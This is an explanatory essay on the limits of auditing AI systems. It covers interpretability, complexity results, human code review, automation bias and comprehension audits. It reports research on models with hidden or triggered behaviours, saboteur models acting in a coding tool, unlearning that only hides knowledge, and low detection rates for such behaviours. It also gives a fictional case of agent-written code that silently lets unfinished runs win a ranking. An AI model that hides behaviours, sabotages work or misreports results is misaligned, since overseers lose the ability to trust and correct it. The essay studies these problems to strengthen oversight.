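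Other evidence is less favourable. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that their dictionaries beat neurons on every measure they tried. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, but AlexNet is an old image model, and Cammarata argues that newer designs are easier to read. By contrast, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's calculations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Several groups have now found neurons more readable than the field had assumed, so the general claim is probably right, even if the 90% figure does not hold. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories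 knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished designs.

If a model's neurons were readable, auditors would not need a replacement model, which introduces errors, but the amount to read would still be a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of these neurons had a perfect ten-word description, an auditor reading 250 words a minute would need almost eight days of nonstop reading to cover one token in the largest model, before studying how the neurons interact.

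Discarding the remaining neurons is also risky in an audit. A 2.9% rise in average error is small, but it can include a large change on a few rare inputs, and a hidden behaviour may appear only on those inputs.

### What an auditor could certify

These methods are best at establishing that something is present. An auditor could certify that a bank's model has a feature for an applicant's postcode, that the feature was active in 80 of 100 test applications, and that suppressing it changed 30 of the recommendations (invented figures). Another auditor could check each part of that statement. However, it covers only those applications, and the feature may have a narrower meaning than the label "postcode" suggests. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single "say during" feature active on all of them.

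Certifying that a mechanism is absent is much harder, because the auditor has to search for it without knowing what it looks like. The dictionary may have no feature for it, or it may lie in the part of the model's activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. It may also be inactive during the audit. For example, a model that cheats only when a contract mentions a certain company may show no sign of this on other contracts.

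Poor detection rates make a clean report weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If a search would find the behaviour with probability s, and never raises a false alarm, then after finding nothing the chance is

0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9]

In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. With those values of s, a clean report lowers the chance from 10% to about 5% or 8%, respectively. Ten clean reports from independent searches at the lower rate would bring it below 1%, but searches with the same tools are not independent, since they share blind spots. The benchmark task was also easier than a real audit, because the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether any guess is good enough to report.

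Even when developers deliberately remove knowledge from a model, it is hard to confirm that the knowledge is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a model could fail every question about the subject and still contain the answers. Shone and Dunlap could detect the difference, but they knew which knowledge to look for. They also studied models that had been given extra training, and found that comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. An auditor who has both versions therefore has much less to search, but can use the comparison to find only what the extra training changed.

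Predicting behaviour on new inputs falls between the two. The explanation from the Dallas experiment correctly predicted what would happen with California, so a good explanation can extend beyond the case that produced it. But an attribution graph describes one output for one prompt, and the researchers found planning in only about half of the poems they examined. To certify a model's behaviour on loan applications in general, an auditor would have to show that the same mechanism operates across a representative sample, and then treat the model's behaviour on unusual applications as unknown.

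Agents add problems that examining their models cannot solve. If the bank's loan agent writes 5,000 tokens while handling an application, and each token takes three hours to trace, tracing one refusal would take 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of full-time work. Even a perfect trace would cover only the agent's model, so it could show how the fraud score influenced the refusal but not how another company calculated the score.

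The software around a model can also change what it does. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models did some damage outside Anthropic's own work when they ran in Claude Code, the programming tool used in their training, but less when they ran in a different coding setup. A loan agent's memory may have a similar effect. Suppose an auditor approves the model in March, and in April the agent saves a note that letters from a certain employer are often forged. The agent may then treat every later applicant from that employer differently, even though its weights are the same.

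## Is there a limit in principle to what people can understand?

Better dictionaries and faster tracing may close some of the gaps that interpretability methods leave today, but others might remain however good the tools become. People who say that nobody can understand a large AI model may mean that nobody can hold every detail of it in mind, that no explanation of it is both short and exact, or that no explanation of it is useful. Only the last claim, if true, would make an auditor's job hopeless, and the best-known arguments mostly don't establish it.

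### Too many details to hold in mind

Someone reading one weight per second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years to read a model with a trillion weights. If every weight counts as relevant, the model is what Humphreys calls essentially opaque to humans, because no one could read them all in a lifetime.

Engineers understand some machines that have too many parts for anyone to examine one by one, so size alone does not settle whether people can understand a system. Reading a processor with 20 billion transistors at one transistor per second would take more than 600 years. Engineers understand it by grouping transistors instead of following each one. A few transistors form a logic gate, which might output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Gates combine into a circuit that adds two numbers, and the processor's instructions are built from such circuits. Someone checking the adder needs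 to know what each gate does but not how its transistors do it, and a programmer can ignore the gates as well.

A processor has these layers because people designed them and wrote down what each should do. Nobody designed comparable layers into a trained network's weights, so an auditor has to find out whether any exist and whether a description of them would be short enough to read.

### Most functions have no short description

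An explanation k bits long is one of 2^k strings of zeros and ones, so explanations of that length can distinguish at most 2^k behaviours. If there are 2^n possible behaviours and k is much smaller than n, nearly all of them have no exact explanation that short.

Suppose a bank asks applicants 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, and a lending rule approves or refuses each one. A full table of the decisions takes 1,048,576 bits, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. A page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000 bits, so at most one rule in 2^1,024,576 has an exact one-page explanation. Fewer than one in a thousand has an exact description at least 11 bits shorter than the table.

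Allowing mistakes shortens explanations only modestly. If an explanation may be wrong for up to 5% of applicants, it covers every rule that differs from it on no more than 5% of the table. For a table of N bits, that is about 2^(0.29N) rules. Covering most of the 2^N possible rules therefore still takes explanations of about 0.71N bits, or 71% of the table's length.

But a typical rule in this count looks like the result of a million coin flips. Two applicants who differ in one answer get unrelated decisions, and past cases don't help predict the next one. Training works only where there is regularity to learn. "Approve anyone with at least 12 yes answers" fits in one sentence, and a network that learned this rule would have the same short explanation however many weights it had. Even without such a short explanation, a network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each describes its lending rule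 in about 160,000 bits. That is less than a sixth of the table's length, so the rule is far from typical. Approximate explanations can also be useful, because a few regularities may account for most of what the network does.

It is unclear how much further the description of a large model can shrink. A trillion 16-bit weights take up 16 trillion bits, over three million times as many as a book of 600,000 characters. An exact, book-length explanation seems very unlikely for a model that has memorised millions of facts, because the facts alone would fill many books. But an explanation can refer to a list without reproducing it. "It works out the state, then recalls the capital" usefully describes part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the Dallas question, although it leaves out every other capital. An auditor cannot work out from the model's size how many such sentences would cover the behaviour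 that matters.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as "approves at least one applicant". For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a lending program would approve at least one applicant. They could take any program Q and write a lending program that first runs Q and then approves everyone. The lending program approves someone only if Q finishes, so the checker would reveal whether Q finishes. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every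 Q, so the checker cannot exist.

This limit applies equally to payroll software, which people still consider auditable. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs. It also depends on programs being able to run forever with unlimited memory. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes. If its inputs also have a maximum length, it has finitely many possible inputs, and an auditor could in principle try them all.

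Whether every input can be tested in practice depends on how many there are. A computer could test all 1,048,576 applicants in the example above very quickly. With 300 yes-or-no questions, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible applicants, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is even closer to the case Rice considered, though its computer's memory is also finite. Because real systems are finite, the obstacle to checking them is the amount of computation required.

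### The cost of explaining one decision

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have fast methods. NP contains those where a fast method can check a proposed solution, though finding one may be slow. A fast method for any "NP-complete" problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

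Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to compare how hard it is to explain different kinds of model. They considered models that turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no decision. In terms of the loan example, their results are as follows:

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Scorecard | Neural network |
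|---|---|---|---|
| How few answers would have to change to reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these particular answers guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of answers that guarantees it? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Hard (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| If some answers are blank, how many ways of filling them in lead to approval? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

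A fast method for any "hard" entry would prove that P = NP. Researchers believe the Σ₂ᵖ and #P entries are harder than the NP-complete ones.

Finding the fewest changes that would reverse a refusal is easy with a scorecard. An auditor ranks the answers by how many points changing each one would gain, then changes them in that order until the applicant passes. This fails for a neural network because the effect of one change can depend on the others. Even simple models are hard to explain in some respects, since one question in the table is hard for a decision tree and another is hard for a scorecard. For the scorecard, though, a fast method can get arbitrarily close to the right count. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, this is not possible for neural networks.

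They also found that, for a restricted type of network, finding the fewest changes is harder with 36 layers than with six. This result depends on a separate assumption about a ranking of problems called the W(Maj) hierarchy.

These are all worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast for every network, including networks built to encode a difficult puzzle. A bank's lending network may be much easier to analyze. Barceló and colleagues list this worst-case focus as a limitation, and they do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

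The difficulty also depends on the size of the explanation. With 300 yes-or-no inputs, an auditor can try every change of one or two inputs in 45,150 tests. Trying every combination of ten changes at a million tests a second would take more than 40,000 years, but a refused applicant would get little use out of a list of ten changes. Even a short reason can still be very hard to check if it is meant as a guarantee. To confirm that two inputs alone ensure a refusal, the auditor has to rule out exceptions among 2^298 ways of filling in the rest.

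### The cost of finding a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about a network's internals. One was whether, for a given input, there is a circuit (a subset of the network's neurons) of at most a certain size that produces the network's output with all the other neurons switched off. Another was which small set of neurons would change the output if someone removed them, held them at a fixed value, or replaced their activations with those from another input.

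These problems are NP-complete even for a single input, and limiting the network's depth does not make them easy. Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest does not help either, because under the usual assumptions no fast method can guarantee a size close to the minimum. Finding a small circuit that works for all possible inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and so probably harder still.

Adolfi and colleagues also found useful questions that are easy:

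- Which neurons are active above some level on every example of one kind, and below it on every example of another? An auditor could look for postcode neurons this way.
- Which circuit is enough to produce the output and contains at least one neuron that it cannot do without? An auditor can switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. In a network of 10,000 neurons, this takes at most 10,000 tests, although the circuit may include many neurons that it doesn't need.
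- Does the output survive the removal of any few neurons from a chosen group? The cost grows steeply with the size of the group but not with the size of the network, so the question is manageable for small groups.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that existing automated methods succeed mainly at the second of these tasks, even when researchers hope to find the smallest circuit. This would help explain why circuits that match a model on test data often fail on other inputs. The explanation is plausible, but a badly designed method could make the same errors on an easy problem. Adolfi and colleagues also say the evidence so far gives little reason to expect trained networks to have a structure that makes the hard questions easy. Later findings that neurons are more readable than researchers had assumed give some reason for optimism, although each neuron is only one part of a circuit.

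An NP-complete problem can also be manageable in practice. An auditor can translate the question about a single input into a standard logic problem called SAT and give it to existing solvers, which often handle large cases well. The question about all inputs probably has no such efficient translation.

### What survives the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some hardness results in computer science rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP that AI has refuted. Solving a 3-SAT problem means choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. ETH held that every method for doing this needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written proof that ETH is false, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for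 3-SAT* (2026) presented a refutation by an internal Claude model. Both companies also produced versions of their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

Neither Barceló and colleagues nor Adolfi and colleagues assume ETH for their main results. Their NP-completeness results stand, though the practical meaning of those results depends on P ≠ NP, which remains open. The new algorithms are far too slow to refute P ≠ NP. Adolfi and colleagues' results about limits such as network depth also assume that some problems in a class called W[1] have no algorithm whose running time grows steeply only with the limited quantity. ETH would have implied this, so the assumption has lost one argument in its favour, but it could still be true. Researchers still use it. Siam (2026), in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, proved new W[1]-hardness results for a problem about logical formulas after ETH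 was refuted.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that a statement derived from ETH may be true even though ETH is false. The algorithm also offers no improvement for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Auditors will therefore not notice any difference in speed.

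### Yampolskiy's thesis and the reply from abstraction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the best-known case that advanced AI is beyond human understanding. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that advanced systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations. If a decision depends on a million factors, a complete explanation is too long to follow, and a short one leaves out factors that influenced the result. A system much more intelligent than people might also use concepts they cannot grasp.

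The argument is convincing about complete accuracy, and the counting argument supports the same conclusion. But the first argument concerns only "some" decisions, and an incomplete explanation can still answer the question someone asked. A refused applicant may need to know which two factors mattered most, while an engineer may need to know whether the model will behave differently next month. Alien concepts would be a more serious problem, because a simplified explanation might leave out what matters. Yet people have repeatedly learned concepts their predecessors lacked, so a concept that is unfamiliar now may still be learnable.

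The reply from abstraction is that people understand complicated things in layers and choose the layer that suits their purpose. Even Erden (2025) accepts part of this. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden calls the internals of neural networks totally incomprehensible, but considers it reasonable to expect some comprehensibility at a higher level of abstraction. Erden objects that current networks lack the modular structure that would provide it.

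*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to decisions about deploying AI. It borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is not literally true but is true enough to reveal something important. Many people can also share an understanding that none of them could hold alone, because a decision-maker may rely on someone else's understanding of a component as long as they say what part the component plays and why that person deserves trust.

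Abstractions can fail without warning. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. Programmers had reasonably assumed that the division instruction was correct, but a table on the chip had missing entries. Engineers could trace the error because they had the chip's design, whereas an auditor who summarises part of a neural network as "detects forged letters" has no design to consult when the summary fails. Useful explanations need not be complete, but each one needs evidence that it holds for the cases where people will rely on it.

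### When a failure to understand is a finding

Auditors learn something even when they cannot find an explanation good enough for a decision. Barrett and colleagues suggest that knowing a very advanced AI system is beyond human understanding could itself be useful. They do not demonstrate this, but their method shows how it might work.

The person responsible for a decision keeps a register of what they do not understand. For each item, they record how well they grasp it and whether the decision depends on it. They can accept a gap if the decision does not depend on it. Otherwise, they have to close it, justify relying on someone else, or treat it as a reason not to decide.

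Barrett and colleagues tried out parts of the method with a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played safety experts and decision-makers. They found that they could not justify general deployment as the company had first proposed it, so they narrowed the agent's use, added controls, and changed the decision to whether the company should invest in more controls and evidence. Because the company was fictional, nobody faced the consequences of a real delay. The team also designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands the case, but did not run them.

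People's failure to understand a model is evidence about the model only if they have seriously tried. It would count, for example, if three teams with full access could not predict which applications the model would refuse. General results such as Rice's theorem and the counting argument are a poor substitute for such attempts because they apply equally to systems that cause no trouble.

The same gap in understanding can matter for one use of a system and not for another. Suppose a bank cannot explain how its network combines payment history with length of residence, despite its best efforts. If the bank uses the network only to suggest which applications a clerk should read first, it may be able to accept the gap. But if it uses the network to refuse applicants who are entitled to accurate reasons, it has good grounds to stop doing so until someone can supply those reasons.

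## How much AI work can people check?

A bank that cannot explain how its neural network works can still have people check the output. Fraud analysts, underwriters and software engineers already check AI's work. These checks protect the bank only if the reviewers have time to read the output and know enough to spot errors.

### A fifth of the work

As an invented example, suppose a company's AI agents write 60,000 lines of code a day and its ten reviewers can together read 12,000, or a fifth. If flaws are equally common throughout the code and the reviewers notice 70% of those in the lines they read, they catch 14% of all flaws. Better training could raise that to 20% at most, because the reviewers would still read only a fifth of the code. The company would need 50 reviewers to read everything, and 100 if the agents doubled their output.

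Reviewers can do better by choosing which fifth to read. If half of the flaws are in the fifth of the code that handles payments, reviewers who read that part catch 35% of all flaws. But they need to know in advance which parts are dangerous. In the warehouse example, the harmful change looked like routine tidying of dates, which a reviewer short of time would probably skip.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes code that experts cannot understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

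### Reviews of public code

To see whether review is keeping up, Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The data cover between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes a quarter, which are changes that a project has accepted into its code, usually after other people have had a chance to comment.

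The median code output of 337 regular contributors rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700, an increase of 183%. It rose by 202% among those with traceable AI use and by 132% among the rest, some of whom probably used AI without leaving a trace. By the last quarter, at least 17% of changes involved AI, counting only those that carried traces of it.

| Measure | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
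| Ordinary changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% |
| Changes with traces of AI that another person reviewed | – | 71% |
| Changes from very high-volume accounts that another person reviewed | 49% | 20% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, ordinary changes | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, changes with traces of AI | – | 1.4 |

Forty-two accounts each merged at least 300 changes in at least one quarter, which suggests automation. Their share of merged changes grew from 4.7% to 15.2%.

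People kept reviewing about 80% of ordinary changes. The gap in review rates between ordinary and AI-assisted changes disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of changes, so a few very busy projects seem to account for it. Even the fall in the review rate for high-volume accounts is much smaller in projects that were active throughout, where people still reviewed 44% of those accounts' changes in June 2026.

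Comments per line have halved partly because changes have become longer. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed ordinary change grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell by only a quarter, from about 1.5 to 1.1. Excluding the high-volume accounts, people wrote roughly twice as many comments in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, but on more than four times as many reviewed lines.

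Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. Good code needs fewer of them, an AI reviewer may have dealt with the small faults first, and the line counts include automatically generated files. An approval doesn't prove that anybody read the code either. *Who Approved This?* (2026), which examines coding agents at a financial technology company, cites GitHub's announcement in September 2026 that Copilot's code review could approve changes. Bodkin and colleagues excluded known bots from their count of human reviews, but an agent working through a person's account would still have counted as that person.

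Companies may have people review a larger or smaller share of changes than open-source projects do. A bank can forbid unreviewed changes, while an AI laboratory can rely on automatic checks that outsiders never see. The study is good evidence of strain in public AI projects, but it doesn't measure what happens inside Anthropic or a bank.

### Why people miss errors in work they do read

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation too readily, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Even a careful person can easily acquire this habit. If an underwriting tool makes a serious mistake in one case out of 200, an underwriter who accepts every recommendation is right 99.5% of the time. An underwriter who spends time checking usually finds nothing and looks slower than colleagues.

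In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers of factories and process plants automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events. Their skills also fade without practice, yet they have to take over in unusual conditions, which demand the most skill. Similarly, an underwriter who has spent three years approving AI drafts may have to write an assessment alone only when a case is too unusual for the tool.

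AI agents add to the work of oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, judging accuracy and safety, and foreseeing side effects. They also argue that having a human in the loop is useful only if the human can independently see what is happening in it.

Fluent writing makes checking even harder, because a reader may stop checking when an answer sounds right. Barrett and colleagues ran an exercise with a fictional robotics company, and one entry in its register of gaps concerned the controls on the AI agent. The decision depended on how well the controls worked, but the person filling in the register understood only what they were for. The same record describes the argument for the controls as so complete that this was a reason for unease.

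### Does using AI make people worse at checking it?

The best-known experiment on this question concerns learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a programming library none of them had used. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also ask an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

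The group with AI scored 17% lower according to the paper, though the difference in means was 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15%. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation and would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010). It was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. This is likely because the median programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them, compared with one error in the AI group.

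AI did not make the group significantly faster on average, although everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
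| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have done better because they were more curious. The experiment lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, an old model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because using them takes even less effort. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not test whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

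Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that Contractor and Reyes ran a trial with 211 people and found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. A set of trials with 1,222 people found harm of about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished work. An employer that wants competent reviewers therefore has reason to care how its staff use AI, though the evidence that how people use it causes the difference is still weak.

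In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum level of understanding, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, for anyone who oversees AI. The overseer must be able to find faults in an output that looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another. An engineer, for example, needs to know what must always hold true in a program and how it can fail, but need not remember the syntax of the programming language.

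They argue that warnings against automation bias, alerts for inattentive staff and occasional manual practice are not enough unless they preserve all three abilities. Employers should test these abilities without AI's help, for instance by planting a bug and asking an engineer to diagnose it. If nobody can pass, the employer should redesign the system, change the person's role or give the responsibility to someone else.

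Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. They offer no measurements to support this, and errors could just as well increase gradually as people lose skills. Testing people without AI makes sense in either case, but any pass mark is a matter of judgement without data.

### Fabricated citations in court

Court filings publicly document what happens when people don't check AI's work. Lawyers must make sure the cases they cite exist, which usually takes a few minutes, and judges can punish those who don't. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. According to Stanford's Pfefferkorn, the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

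Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 116 cases on 25 May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 1,398 in early May 2026. The latest exact count, from the legal software vendor Vaquill, is 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). But the number involving lawyers is also rising. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* lists 14 such American decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

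The people who judge the filings sometimes fail as well. Charlotin lists a Georgia case, *Payne v. State*, in which a prosecutor and a judge both relied on AI. The state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. Readers can send in cases he has missed. The database omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer quietly withdrew before the court commented on them. Other collections have different rules. A British tracker that reached 100 cases in October 2026 includes suspected as well as confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

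The count is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Roughly speaking:

Cases listed = AI-assisted filings × share with a fake citation × share of those that reach the database

Suppose, using invented figures, that lawyers make 100,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, 1% contain a fake, and 10% of those reach the database, giving 100 cases. The next year they make 500,000 such filings, 0.5% contain a fake, and 20% of those reach the database, giving 500 cases. The database gains five times as many cases in the second year even though the error rate has halved. In reality, the number of AI-assisted filings and the share of fakes that reach the database have probably both risen, since more lawyers use AI and courts now know what to look for. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider using software to check citations in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts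 by automatically verifying citations?*

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found leading AI legal research tools produced false or unsupported material at rates of 17% to 33%. These rates are for the tools' answers before a lawyer checks them, not for court filings.

The database therefore cannot show whether lawyers are becoming more careless, but it does show that people sometimes fail to check even when they have a clear duty, face a real penalty and could check easily. A code reviewer has a harder task, because no one can look up whether 600 lines of code are sound.

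### Examining the people

Since nobody can read everything, Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling the work and questioning the people responsible for it. They call this a comprehension audit and compare it to the oral defence of a thesis. They intend it for AI laboratories but suggest that other software companies could adapt it.

An auditor, preferably from outside the company, picks a "contribution", such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains its models. The work may involve hundreds of AI agents, but whoever directed it and accepted the results must answer for it. The auditor studies the contribution without telling the team, then calls a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. Team members may use AI to find a file but not to compose an answer. For each important aspect of the contribution, at least one of them has to be able to answer questions about it.

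Team members need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the reasons for their decisions, and to know the results well. They do not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows. If the team falls short, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team meets the standard. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release anything.

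A fictional example in the proposal shows what such an audit might catch. Agents wrote about 70% of a program that runs training experiments, ranks the resulting models and passes the best one to other teams. Every automatic test passed, and a person reviewed every change. The team leader tells the auditor that the program leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking. A colleague then opens the code and finds that it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether one has, and the team fails the audit.

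In a second example, an engineer draws a poorly supported conclusion from an odd test result but can explain what the team did and what remains unknown. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. A pass therefore means that someone understands the work, but the work may still be unsound.

### What 17 audits can find

If a fraction f of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability d, the auditor needs 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ to be at least d, which gives:

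n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

At a failure rate of 25%, an auditor needs 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) is just over 16. The number of audits rises to 44 at a failure rate of 10%, 90 at 5%, and 459 at 1%.

The number of audits needed does not depend on how much the agents produce. Seventeen audits work as well for 10,000 contributions as for 500, which is a great advantage over reading the code. But they would cover only 0.17% of the 10,000, so they can reveal a widespread loss of understanding but will almost certainly miss any particular flaw.

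"Detecting" a 25% failure rate means finding at least one failure, not estimating the rate. If the true rate were 5%, 17 audits would find at least one failure 58% of the time. The formula also assumes that failures are independent and that the auditor recognises each one. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs 35 audits instead of 17.

### Cost, cramming and blame

No laboratory has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or around 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of laboratory staff time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. A large laboratory could easily manage this, but finding auditors who know enough may be harder.

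The estimate leaves out the larger burden. To prepare for an audit, engineers would have to spend time understanding work they now approve at a glance, and a failed audit could delay a release. For a laboratory racing its competitors, this would matter far more than the 150 hours. However, the purpose of the audit is to ensure that people understand the work, so objecting to the burden of understanding it means objecting to that purpose.

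Staff could also cram for an audit. Short notice limits how much they can learn, and follow-up questions expose rehearsed answers, as in the example of the unfinished runs. But an AI assistant might still teach an engineer a great deal overnight. Auditors are supposed to grade what the team understood when it approved the work, so they also look at design notes and records of decisions. Relying on these documents is the weakest part of the plan, because an agent may have written good notes too. Cramming does less harm before approval, when people can still use what they learn to stop a mistake.

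The remaining objection is that an audit could turn engineers into scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by making understanding a collective responsibility and barring managers from using the results in discipline or performance reviews. But those managers still receive the report, and everyone at the meeting knows who could not answer. Lin and colleagues offer a fairer principle, that responsibility should depend on a person's actual ability to verify and intervene. If a company gives one engineer the output of 50 agents and no time to read it, the finding should count against whoever set that workload.

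## Can results be trusted without understanding the system that produced them?

Code that nobody at a company can explain may still work. People use calculators for years without knowing what the circuits do, because the answers keep turning out right. A bank could likewise judge its AI system only by its results.

### Medicines and employees

In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that doctors already rely on some treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered its mechanism, and researchers are still unsure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors use both because trials and experience show that patients get better. London concluded that a diagnostic system's accuracy in careful tests should count for more than an explanation of how it works.

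A convincing explanation can even do harm. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. A large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque algorithms hold them to a higher standard than they hold people. Banks don't examine how their underwriters' brains produce decisions, and the reasons people give for a decision often have little to do with how they made it. Zerilli and colleagues thought it fair to ask an algorithm for the kind of reasons people give one another, but not for more.

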